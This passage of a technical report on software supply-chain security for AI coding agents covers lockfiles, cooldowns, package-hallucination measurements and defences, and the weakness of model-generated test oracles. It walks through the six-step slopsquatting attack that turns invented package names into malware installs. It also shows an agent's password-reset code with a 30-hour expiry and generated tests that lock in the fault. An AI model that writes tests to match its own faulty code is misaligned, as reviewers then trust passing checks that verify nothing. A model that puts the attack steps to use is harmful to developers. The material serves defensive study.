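8. Does the package run scripts during installation? Many npm packages can, and a Python package that arrives as source code may run build code. A team can disable the scripts, choose a prebuilt version or read the code first.
9. Is the version locked? The lockfile should contain the exact version and a hash, which is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

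A new package often brings in its own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, which can be just as dangerous. Nobody can research hundreds of them by hand. A hook can check that each package exists and how old it is before installation, and a merge gate can check for vulnerabilities and verify provenance and the lockfile. A person can then focus on whether the package is needed and whether it is the right one.

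### What locking a version achieves

If a dependency's version isn't locked, the package can become malicious after a careful review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how researchers at the security firm SafeDep demonstrated this in January 2026. In the attack, an author publishes a harmless script that names a dependency without a version. The dependency is also harmless at that time, or doesn't exist yet, so a reviewer has nothing malicious to find. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script downloads it the next time it runs. Locking the dependency's version prevents this attack.

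Where a project fixes a dependency's version matters. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) studied pinning, which means specifying one exact version in the manifest instead of accepting a range. Using a large sample of npm packages and GitHub repositories, they simulated which versions npm would have installed at past dates over 12 months. They measured exposure to malicious updates by counting "floating" dependencies, which accept new versions automatically.

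Pinning left projects with more outdated packages and more known vulnerabilities, as its critics expected. It also gave little protection against malicious updates, because a project can pin only its direct dependencies, which are usually a small part of the total. According to the coefficients in the study, pinning reduces the number of floating dependencies by roughly 17% in a project with 50 dependencies but increases it by roughly 13% in a project with 2,000. The effect changes direction at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample had at least that many.

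The increase occurs because npm can install several versions of the same package. If several packages need the same dependency, npm tries to find one version that suits them all. Exact pins make this harder, so npm installs several versions, and each can bring in further floating dependencies. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning to help slightly there but to cause more version conflicts.

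The study recommends that applications commit a lockfile to the repository, which also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies. For a login service, the lockfile is therefore much more important than exact versions in the manifest. It helps a library less, because a library's lockfile has no effect on the projects that install it. Only 44% of the GitHub repositories in the sample had committed a lockfile. The study simulated exposure and did not count real attacks, so it shows how many openings pinning leaves, but not how often attackers use them.

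### What the security frameworks measure

Three frameworks each assess a different part of the dependency check. Scorecard, an OpenSSF tool, examines the repository of the project that makes the package. It scores the project out of 10 on each of about 18 practices, such as code review, and calculates a weighted average.

SLSA assesses how a package was built. Build Level 1 requires provenance, Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and Level 3 requires that service to protect builds from interfering with each other.

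The Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F) assesses the organisation that uses a package. Microsoft developed it and gave it to OpenSSF in 2022. It has four maturity levels. At the lowest, an organisation scans its dependencies and keeps a list of them. At the highest, it rebuilds important packages from source on its own servers.

| Step | Scorecard | SLSA | S2C2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Needed | No | No | No |
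| 2. Name exists | No | No | Partly, if developers can install only from an approved collection |
| 3. Intended project | No | Partly, since provenance names the source repository | Partly, through the approved collection |
| 4. Age | Partly, since a repository under 90 days old gets no points for maintenance | No | No |
| 5. Known vulnerabilities | Yes, using OSV | No | Yes |
| 6. Signed provenance | Partly, by looking for signed releases | Yes | Yes, at higher levels |
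| 7. Maintenance | Yes | Partly, in separate levels for source code | Partly, by looking for abandoned packages |
| 8. Install scripts | No | No | Partly, through malware scans at higher levels |
| 9. Locked version | Only for the package's own build | No | Partly, through integrity checks |

None of the frameworks includes a check that the package is needed, and they give little help with recognising the intended project. These are the most immediate questions when an agent suggests a package, because the agent may have invented the name.

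A good Scorecard result shows that a project follows certain practices, not that its code is correct or that reviewers caught its flaws. A contributor to the compression tool XZ Utils spent a long time gaining the maintainer's trust and planted a backdoor, which was discovered in 2024. A tool that looks for reviews and recent activity can easily miss an attacker who takes part in both. A low score can also be harmless, for example if a small library is finished and rarely needs changes.

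He et al. argue that pinning shouldn't count towards a security score. Their simulation supports this for the version ranges in a manifest. The argument is weaker for build scripts and workflow files, which Scorecard's check mainly covers, because a project chooses those versions itself and npm doesn't try to combine them.

A high SLSA level shows that the package came from the stated source through a well-protected build. The provenance will still be valid if the source contains a backdoor. A high S2C2F level describes an organisation's general process and doesn't certify any particular package.

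### An example: a token library for a login service

Suppose an agent is working on a Python login service that has to accept tokens from the company's identity provider. Each token is a signed statement that a user has logged in. The packages and results in this example are invented, but a team could run these checks.

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Python's standard library can't verify these tokens, and handwritten signature checks are easy to get wrong | Continue |
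| Name exists | The agent asks for `authtoken-verify`; the registry has no such package | The hook blocks the installation |
| Name exists, second attempt | The agent asks for `tokenverfy`; the registry has it | Continue |
| Age of package | 12 days, with one maintainer who has no other packages | The hook blocks the installation |
| Intended project | The identity provider's documentation links to `tokenverify`, with an "i" | A person chooses this package |
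| Age of releases | The package is nine years old; 3.1.4 is 40 days old, and 3.2.0 came out yesterday | Prefer 3.1.4 |
| Known vulnerabilities | The agent wants 3.1.2, but OSV returns a flaw that lets attackers forge tokens, fixed in 3.1.4 | Reject 3.1.2 |
| Signed provenance | The signature on 3.1.4 is valid, and the record names the expected repository | Continue |
| Maintenance | Scorecard gives 7.2 overall, with full marks for maintenance and low marks for pinning | Continue |
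| Install scripts | A prebuilt version is available and runs no code during installation | Install the prebuilt version |
| Locked version | The lockfile contains `tokenverify` 3.1.4 and one transitive dependency, both with hashes | Open the pull request |

The pull request changes the lockfile, so the merge gate repeats the vulnerability scan and GitHub requests approval from the owner of the authentication code. The agent's first three choices were an invented package, a probably malicious package and a vulnerable version, and the team caught all three before the merge.

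Suppose the agent's new code calls the library with signature verification turned off, perhaps because a test was failing. Anyone can then forge a token and log in, but every result in the table stays the same because the dependency checks cover the library and not how the service uses it. Catching this mistake requires the code owner to read the call or a test to try a forged token. OWASP recommends that people write the security tests for authentication by hand, partly for this reason.

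### The latest release or a cooldown

In the example, version 3.1.4 had the security fix and was 40 days old. If the fix had first appeared in yesterday's release, two sensible rules would have conflicted. One is to install the latest release, because it contains all known fixes. The other is a cooldown, which allows a release only after it has been public for a set number of days.

The argument for updating immediately is that attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. The programmer Simon Willison supports cooldowns but acknowledges that someone could exploit the flaw during any delay. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* adds that age is weak evidence of safety, because some malicious packages are designed to stay inactive for longer than any waiting period. Sonatype has an interest in this view because it sells tools that examine packages,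 but its point about patient attackers is right.

The argument for waiting is that people usually detect malicious releases quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attack in September 2025 on chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages with a combined two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for about two hours, long enough for automated update tools to propose them to many projects, but a one-day cooldown would have avoided them. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in eight of the ten attacks examined by William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, the malicious release was a danger for less than a week.

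Such counts include only discovered attacks, so they probably make cooldowns look somewhat better than they are. Even so, a risk that lasts a few hours is easy to avoid, but many companies don't. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

Another objection is that cooldowns only work if somebody else installs the release first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people without a cooldown become unpaid testers, and that registries should instead hold back every new release for a few days. In a forum discussion of that essay, someone who had written an early post in favour of cooldowns replied that security companies' scanners had found the recent malware, so its discovery didn't depend on victims. If that is generally true,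 cooldowns would work even if everyone used them. A delay at the registry would also protect people who never change their settings, but an individual project can't introduce one.

Cooldowns were still uncommon in early 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. Of these, 135 (9%) added a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason. None of the 135 had dropped cooldowns entirely by the end of the period.

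The most common delay was seven days, used in 64% of the configurations with a general delay. This may reflect tool defaults more than careful choices. In 43 cases, the project was responding to a warning from a security checker such as zizmor, and Nesbitt notes that zizmor's default threshold is seven days. Tanaka and colleagues did not measure whether the delays prevented any attacks, and they say their results don't show that seven days is the best choice. They also excluded one repository that had no delay because it had written `default` instead of `default-days`.

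In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that the cooldown applies only to routine updates, and security updates still open immediately. This resolves most of the conflict, but GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that the exemption works only if the repository has security updates, the dependency graph and alerts switched on. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, similarly lifts the cooldown when the installed version has a known vulnerability.

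A few projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study exempt entire packages instead, including cryptographic libraries, so that fixes arrive quickly. This is riskier because it also lets in a malicious release of the same library immediately, and attackers have good reason to target cryptographic code. The exemption should depend on a published advisory about the installed version, not on the release notes, since an attacker who can publish a release can also describe it as an urgent fix.

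For the login service, a combined rule could look like this:

1. Routine updates wait seven days.
2. If an advisory affects the installed version, the team moves to the oldest release that fixes it, without waiting. If that release is less than seven days old, a person first reads what changed.
3. A package that is new to the project must be at least 30 days old, and the chosen release must be at least seven days old unless the second rule applies.
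4. The code owner must approve any other exception and record the reason.

Choosing the oldest fixed release often satisfies both sides, as it did with version 3.1.4. But some projects fix security flaws without publishing an advisory, and under the rule those fixes will wait with the routine updates.

The cooldown rule also has to cover packages that the agent installs. Dependabot's cooldown affects only the updates it proposes, so an agent that runs `pip install` can still download a release that is ten minutes old. According to Nesbitt, most major package managers for JavaScript and Python now have their own cooldown setting. If a package manager has none, the team needs a hook or an approved collection of packages to enforce the wait.

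## Experiments on the dependencies that models choose

Checking every dependency takes time, and a strict check sometimes blocks a good package. Checking is worthwhile only if AI coding assistants often choose bad dependencies and the checks reliably stop them. Researchers can test both conditions experimentally by giving a model the same task many times and searching a public registry for every package it names.

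### How an invented name becomes an attack

An invented package name does little harm as long as nobody has registered it. The installation fails, and the developer or the agent looks for the real package. Slopsquatting makes the installation succeed. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, breaks the attack into six steps:

1. The attacker asks one or more models many programming questions and collects the names of packages that don't exist.
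2. The attacker registers a malicious package under each name. This is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload.
3. Later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
4. The answer contains one of the invented names.
5. The developer installs the package, and the package manager downloads the attacker's version.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

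The attacker does not have to contact the developer or tamper with the model. The only significant expense is the search for names in step 1. Churilov asked each of five models roughly 40,000 questions for an estimated $1,160 in fees, which a single criminal could afford.

### How often models invent packages

In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues published a large early measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models of 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures now serve mainly as a baseline.

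In April 2026, Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models. About half the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Half asked for Python and half for JavaScript. Each model answered each question once, which produced 199,840 answers. Churilov extracted the package names from install commands and import statements, and checked them against the live PyPI and npm registries in November.

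| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

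GPT-5.4-mini is last in one column and first in another because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, now performs about as well as the commercial ones. The commercial models have hardly improved since 2024. They may not have improved at all, because Churilov removed several kinds of false alarm that the 2024 figures probably still include.

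These false alarms also explain why the rates are about a fifth lower than the 4.62% to 6.10% that Churilov first published. The earlier versions of the study compared names with a fixed list from 2025. In the new version, a name counts as nonexistent only if two separate lookups both fail, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If somebody registered the package after the model had named it, the name still counts as invented. Across the five models, the new rules removed 1,592 of 7,955 supposed inventions:

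- 906 were import names of real packages. A Python program loads the image library OpenCV with `import cv2`, for example, but the package is called `opencv-python`. The code is correct, even though no package called `cv2` needs to exist.
- 305 were names that no registry would accept, such as names with spaces.
- 299 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old list.
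- 82 were unclear cases and minor variants.

The live lookup itself therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the correction, and the treatment of import names for more than half.

A team that writes its own hook can easily make the same mistake. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a checker for Python packages. Its first version rejected every attempt on 79% of the test prompts, and most of these early alarms were false. After Raj and Sahu fixed how the checker extracted names and added a short list of import names, the figure fell to about 30% on an overlapping set of prompts. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error in other measurements, which counted modules that come with Python, such as `os` and `json`, as invented packages because no registry lists them. In the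 paper's own tests, this error raised the apparent hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error and found no cases.

### Shared names and registrations

All five models invented 104 package names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registers one of these names can reach users of several companies' models. Some names are unavailable, because four of the npm names are in an existing organisation's namespace and PyPI blocks some names too. Churilov suggests that the models share these errors because they learned from the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which use an informal name for a package. If so, one company can't solve the problem for the others by improving its own model.

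To find out whether anyone exploits such names, Churilov checked about six months later how many had been registered, and found 25 of 2,282, or about 1%. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes reserve names to protect people, so the rate of registration may be higher than the rate of attack.

Churilov published the list of shared names by mistake on 30 April 2026, a day after reporting it privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The mistake allowed a test of whether publishing the names attracts attackers. About 1% of the names in each group were registered, 1 of the 104 published and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished. The groups were small, however, so the comparison could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

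The models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware, even after the registries had removed it. Thirteen are on npm, which has replaced the malicious packages with harmless placeholders. Socket judged one such placeholder on Churilov's list to be unexploitable, so the npm names are probably safe now. The other ten are on PyPI, where the packages are gone, and these names are more worrying unless PyPI has blocked them.

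The models in this study answered from memory, without tools. A coding agent can search a registry or see an installation fail, and Churilov notes that looking packages up could eliminate the problem. The models were also not the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models might do better, although Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the measured rates may be too low, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training.

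### YUL: a hook against stale versions

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested coding agents that did have tools. The study mainly concerned real packages with outdated version numbers, which models often reproduce from their training data.

YUL is a hook for the harnesses Claude Code and OpenCode. When the model's output would change a manifest or run an install command with a fixed version, the hook looks up each dependency in its registry. It blocks the action in three cases:

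- The manifest asks for one exact version, and a newer release exists.
- It asks for a range that leaves out the newest release. For example, `pandas<3` rules out version 3.0.6.
- The package doesn't exist.

The error message gives the correct version if there is one, and the hook checks the model's next attempt in the same way.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks based on the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems. No task mentioned a dependency. One task was to create a Python project for "heavy numerical array and matrix computations", leaving the agent to choose NumPy. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task three times without the hook and three times with it, 720 runs in total. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent did not declare the expected package, usually because it wrote the feature itself.

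| Ecosystem | Opus: stale without hook | Opus: stale choices corrected with hook | DeepSeek: stale without hook | DeepSeek: stale choices corrected with hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 19 of 30 | 22 of 22 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 23 | 1 of 1 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 |
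| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | No stale choices | 0 of 23 | No stale choices |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | No stale choices | 0 of 8 | No stale choices |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 39 of 42 (93%) | 54 of 139 (39%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

With the hook installed, 3 of 144 Opus runs (2.1%) and 2 of 148 DeepSeek runs (1.4%) started with a stale version and did not end on the latest release.

### Why the ecosystems differ

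The differences depend mostly on whether the agent has a convenient command that finds the latest version. In Go, Rust, JavaScript and Python, both agents usually ran a command such as `go get` or `npm install`, which looks up the version in the registry and records it. The stale versions in Rust appeared when an agent typed the version number into the manifest instead.

Maven has no equally convenient command. Opus looked up the versions on Maven's central registry in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. In all three runs of one task, for example, DeepSeek declared version 5.11.4 of a testing library whose latest release was 6.1.3. A lookup didn't always help, because DeepSeek twice used a search service that was out of date.

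GitHub Actions runs a repository's automated checks, and its workflow files can load ready-made steps from other repositories. These steps have no install command, and both agents wrote the version from memory every time. A typical result was `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Models also have trouble with the names of these steps. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested four older models without tools and could not find between 70% and 96% of the steps that the models named.

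GitHub Actions has a large effect on the overall result. Without it, the stale share would be 10% for Opus (12 of 116 runs) and 22% for DeepSeek (24 of 109). Its stale versions may also be less serious than they look, because the label `v4` usually refers to the newest release in the version 4 series, so a project that uses it still receives any fixes the maintainers publish for that series.

YUL replaces the label with a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. This also improves security, because someone who controls a repository can move a label to different code but can't change which code a hash identifies. A project that uses a fixed hash doesn't receive later fixes automatically, though, so it needs a tool such as Dependabot to update the hash.

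### Where the hook failed

The five failures had three different causes.

In two Rust runs, Opus declared a stale dependency in a part of the manifest that applies only to certain Windows systems, which the hook didn't read. (One of these runs used the older Opus 4.8 because a safeguard had flagged the request and switched models.) The developers can fix this gap because a Rust manifest has a limited number of places for dependencies, but they can't do the same for manifests that are programs, such as Python's `setup.py`, which can assemble their dependency lists in any number of ways.

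Two DeepSeek runs failed because the model rejected the hook's message as a possible attack. YUL recommended releases newer than the model's training data, with long hashes that the model could not recognise. In one case the output read, "This could be a prompt injection attempt embedded in tool output." Similar doubts appeared in 9 of the 30 GitHub Actions runs with the hook, though in most of these the agent eventually chose the recommended version. Opus never expressed such doubts. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat them like messages from the user, while OpenCode presents them as ordinary error messages. A team that writes a hook should therefore make the message's source clear to the model. A general instruction to trust error messages would be a bad solution, because attackers can write those too.

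In the last failure, Opus deliberately kept an older version for compatibility, which was arguably the right decision. Both agents made similar choices in several tasks, such as a project for a very old version of Java that current Kotlin releases don't support. A strict rule requiring the latest release counts these choices as errors, so teams need a way to approve exceptions. The rule also conflicts with a cooldown, but a team could change it to require the newest release that has passed the cooldown.

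The effect is so large that there is little doubt the hook works on these tasks. However, the three repetitions are not fully independent. Opus had exactly 14 stale runs in each repetition without the hook, probably in much the same tasks, so the sample is closer to 50 independent cases than to 146. The study also doesn't show how much a hook adds to a good instruction. OpenSSF suggests telling the assistant to prefer the latest stable release. Sharma and colleagues call this weak, but they did not test it. For a model that usually looks versions up anyway, a sentence in the instruction file might achieve a good part of the improvement with almost no effort.

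There is less evidence on invented packages, because all the tasks were based on very popular packages and the agents had little reason to invent any. In one staged test, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without checking the registry. The agent tried, and the hook blocked the change.

### Defences inside the model

A hook corrects the model's output after the fact. Other defences try to prevent invented names from appearing in the output at all.

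One of these is retrieval, which searches a package list for entries related to the task and adds them to the prompt. Djire and colleagues compared it with six other methods on eight small open models, using 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. Retrieval worked best overall, lowering the average rate of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%. It helped in Python, Ruby and Rust but raised the rate for JavaScript in seven of the eight models, in one case from 34% to 61%. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or its settings. A team should therefore measure the effect of retrieval in its own programming language before relying on it.

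The other methods had smaller or less consistent effects. The simplest, greedy decoding, always chooses the most probable next piece of text instead of drawing one at random. It lowered the average to 25.6% and kept the recommendations more useful than the other methods tested for usefulness, which did not include retrieval. Some more complicated methods made the problem worse.

Djire and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for a package that didn't exist. This could happen if a developer copies a wrong name from a forum or an attacker puts one in a project's documentation. The rates of nonexistent packages rose steeply. For Mistral 7B, the best model under normal conditions, the rate rose from 8–25%, depending on the language, to 47–77%. Retrieval and repeated self-correction helped most here, but in most cases a large share of the packages still did not exist.

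Li and Gao asked the model to confirm its own suggestions. The model listed the packages in its answer, said whether each one existed, and then rewrote the code using only the packages it had confirmed. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the share of invented packages from about 7.5% (146 of 1,925) to 3.6% (57 of 1,569). A single instruction not to recommend nonexistent packages reduced it only to 6.4%. OpenSSF's sample text for assistants contains a similar instruction, so this result suggests that such text has a modest effect, at least on an older model.

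Asking the model for confirmation works better than a plain instruction, but the model still relies on its training. A registry lookup can give the correct answer to the same question, usually in well under a second, so there is little reason to ask the model if the computer has a network connection.

Another approach is to train the model further on examples without invented packages. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spracklen and colleagues used this method to reduce one model's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7% and another's from 26.3% to 10.3%. But both models became much worse at programming. The first model's score on a standard test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

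### Restricted decoding

PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues developed, makes it impossible for the model to write certain invented names. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. PackMonitor changes these probabilities as follows:

1. A program watches the output and does nothing until `pip install` appears in a block of code.
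2. From then on, it compares the beginning of the package name with a list of all 706,618 packages on PyPI.
3. It sets the probability of a token to zero if no name on the list could continue that way.
4. It lets the name end only when the result is a complete name on the list.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor with five open models from 2023 and 2024. It reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3% and 8% to zero for every model, as its design guarantees. It added an average delay of between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds per answer. Scores on a programming test did not change, but the test is a weak check for side effects because it consists of writing short functions, which seldom involves an install command.

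The guarantee covers only package names after `pip install` in a chat answer, not those in manifests or other files, and Liu and colleagues did not test the method with coding agents. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities during generation, so a company can add it to its own model and anyone can add it to an open model, but customers of a closed model generally can't.

A name on the list can still be the wrong one. Suppose a model has started to write `google-protobuf`, an invented name for the real package `protobuf`. If PackMonitor steps in after `google-`, the model has to finish with a real package name that starts with those letters, and that package may have nothing to do with the task. The invented name would have caused an installation error and alerted someone, but PackMonitor hides the mistake, so a person still needs to check that the package is the intended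 one.

| Defence | Measured effect on invented packages | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | From 29.7% to 18.1% on average, but worse for JavaScript | Nothing |
| Asking the model to confirm | From 7.5% to 3.6% | Nothing |
| Further training | From 16.1% to 2.7% and from 26.3% to 10.3% | Nothing |
| Restricted decoding | From between 3% and 8% to zero | Every name after `pip install` is on the supplied list |
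| Hook with a registry lookup | Blocked the one staged case | Every dependency that the hook can read exists and allows the latest release |

The percentages come from different models and questions, so they can't be used to rank the first three methods. The last column is more important for security-critical software. Only the last two methods offer any guarantee, because a program checks the name against a list and the model's output can't change the result. A hook is the more practical of the two for most teams, since it works with any model and also covers manifests.

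### From a bad dependency to a security defect

An existence check no longer helps once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu's checker first looks for the name on PyPI, then uses a statistical classifier to judge whether an existing package looks suspicious. It flagged 179 package names in the output of two Llama models. About half of these were already on PyPI, so an existence check would have let them through. The most common was `pil`, which resembles the import name of the image library Pillow. The researchers did not show that any of these packages were malicious, and many of their prompts were designed to trick the models.

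The classifier relies mainly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, and an attacker can fake the link. Age limits on packages and having a person look up the official name are better protection against a package that an attacker has already registered.

If 4% to 5% of the package names that models mention are invented, and someone registers 1% of those invented names within six months, then roughly one mention in 2,000 leads to a recently registered package. A project whose agent adds 50 packages a year would add one about every 40 years, and that package might be harmless. The true risk could be higher, because attackers would choose the names that models produce most often, or lower, because agents can look names up. Across millions of projects, even a small risk gives attackers enough victims. For a single project, checking each package guards against a rare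 but serious event and takes almost no time.

Stale versions are far more common, but many are harmless. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues, which found that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. Updating might not remove the difference, because teams that neglect updates may neglect other things too. A check for known vulnerabilities is more direct. Sharma and colleagues describe a hook by Bagmar and Saraf that blocks packages that are misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known to be vulnerable. It caught 10 of 11 staged attacks. The hook accepts old versions with no known flaws, which also makes it easier to combine with a cooldown.

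The experiments are good evidence that an automatic lookup removes nonexistent packages and nearly all stale versions from the declarations it can read. They are much weaker evidence about escaped defects, because neither Churilov's study nor the YUL trial measured how many vulnerabilities reached a finished program or how many break-ins the checks prevented. For stale versions, researchers could start by checking every version declared in the existing YUL runs against a vulnerability database and comparing the runs with and without the hook. For slopsquatting, a trial would need many thousands of package choices to observe even a few dangerous ones, so evidence of actual harm is more likely to come from real repositories and incident reports.

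## Experiments on the tests that models write

Dependency checks cannot find mistakes in a project's own code, such as a call that turns off signature verification. Tests can find such mistakes if their expected results are correct, which is far from certain when the same assistant wrote both the code and the tests.

### The oracle problem

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, such as a function. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into a prefix, which prepares the inputs and calls the code, and an oracle, which is the expected result. The paper reviews 178 publications and finds that feedback from compilers and test runs helps models produce tests that work. Ensuring that the oracle is correct remains an open problem.

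The difficulty is where the model gets the expected result. A typical test generator works like this:

1. The model receives the code and chooses inputs for it.
2. It works out what the code returns for those inputs, either by following the code or from the output of a run.
3. It writes this result into the test as the correct one.
4. The tool runs the test. If the test fails, the model revises it or the tool discards it.

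The remaining tests will pass on this code whether or not the code is right. They may still catch a later change that alters the behaviour by accident, but they can't detect a fault already in the code, because their expected results match the faulty behaviour.

Suppose a password-reset link must work only once, and only for 30 minutes after the service sends it. A coding agent writes this function, in which all times are in seconds:

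```python
def can_reset(sent_at, now, used):
    age = now - sent_at
    return not used and age <= 30 * 60 * 60
```

Thirty minutes is 30 × 60 = 1,800 seconds. The agent has multiplied by 60 once too often, and the link works for 108,000 seconds, or 30 hours. Anyone who gets into the user's mailbox the next morning can still take over the account. The agent then generates three tests from the function:

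```python
def test_accepts_link_at_limit():
    assert can_reset(sent_at=1000, now=109000, used=False)

def test_refuses_link_after_limit():
    assert not can_reset(sent_at=1000, now=109001, used=False)

def test_refuses_used_link():
    assert not can_reset(sent_at=1000, now=1060, used=True)
```

All three pass, and their names are what a reviewer would hope to see. The first test confirms that the service accepts a link 29 and a half hours after it should have expired. A person who starts from the requirement would write something like this instead:

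```python
def test_refuses_link_after_31_minutes():
    assert not can_reset(sent_at=1000, now=1000 + 31 * 60, used=False)
```

This test fails and reveals the fault. Its author didn't have to spot the extra multiplication, or even read the function.

### Coverage and mutation score

Teams often judge a set of tests, called a test suite, by a score. The simplest score is line coverage, the percentage of the code's lines that the tests execute. The first generated test alone brings coverage of `can_reset` to 100%, and coverage would stay at 100% if somebody deleted the word `assert` from all the tests.

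Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool plants one small fault at a time in the code, and each altered version is a mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them, and the score leaves these equivalent mutants out:

**mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)**

Suppose a tool makes ten mutants of `can_reset` and runs the three generated tests on them.

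| Change to the code | A test that fails |
|---|---|
| `now + sent_at` instead of `now - sent_at` | Accepts link at limit |
| `not` removed | Accepts link at limit |
| `or` instead of `and` | Refuses link after limit |
| `<` instead of `<=` | Accepts link at limit |
| `>` instead of `<=` | Accepts link at limit |
| 30 becomes 31 | Refuses link after limit |
| First 60 becomes 61 | Refuses link after limit |
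| Last 60 becomes 59 | Accepts link at limit |
| Last 60 becomes 1 | Accepts link at limit |
| The two conditions around `and` swap places | None (equivalent) |

The suite kills nine mutants, and one is equivalent, so the score is 9 / (10 − 1) = 100%.

However, the ninth mutant is the correct program, because 30 × 60 × 1 is 1,800 seconds. The generated suite rejects it, and the tool counts the rejection as a success. Mutation testing uses the current code as its standard, just as the test generator did. A perfect score therefore means the suite will detect almost any change in behaviour, including a fix for the fault.

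*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well scores on these criteria predict whether a test suite finds faults. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four public benchmarks. Some of the task descriptions were deliberately vague or incomplete. The researchers found 73,785 faulty programs and kept only the hardest fault for each model and task, 6,066 in all.

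They then built suites from tests that models had written, adding tests at random until each suite matched the whole collection on line coverage, mutation score or branch coverage (the share of the code's yes-or-no outcomes that the tests reach). On average, the suites triggered about a third of the faults, meaning that the faulty program gave a different result from the correct one on at least one test input. But the suites detected only 1–2%, mostly because the tests' expected results were wrong.

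Suites with a high mutation score did barely better than suites with high line coverage, although mutation testing takes much more computing time. The researchers had removed every fault that more than a quarter of the tests triggered, so ordinary faults would be easier to find than the ones they kept. But developers are likely to notice easy faults even without a good suite.

### Generated tests in the history of a project

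In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied what happens when developers merge generated tests without checking them. They used 145 pull requests from three large Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. They planted 60,780 small faults in the code around these changes. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model given both the correct and faulty versions could write a test that caught it.

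Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, but not the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that executed the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code, then sorted the tests into four types.

| Type | On faulty code | On correct code | In the reset example | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
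|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | Refuses link after 31 minutes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | Accepts link at (wrong) limit | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
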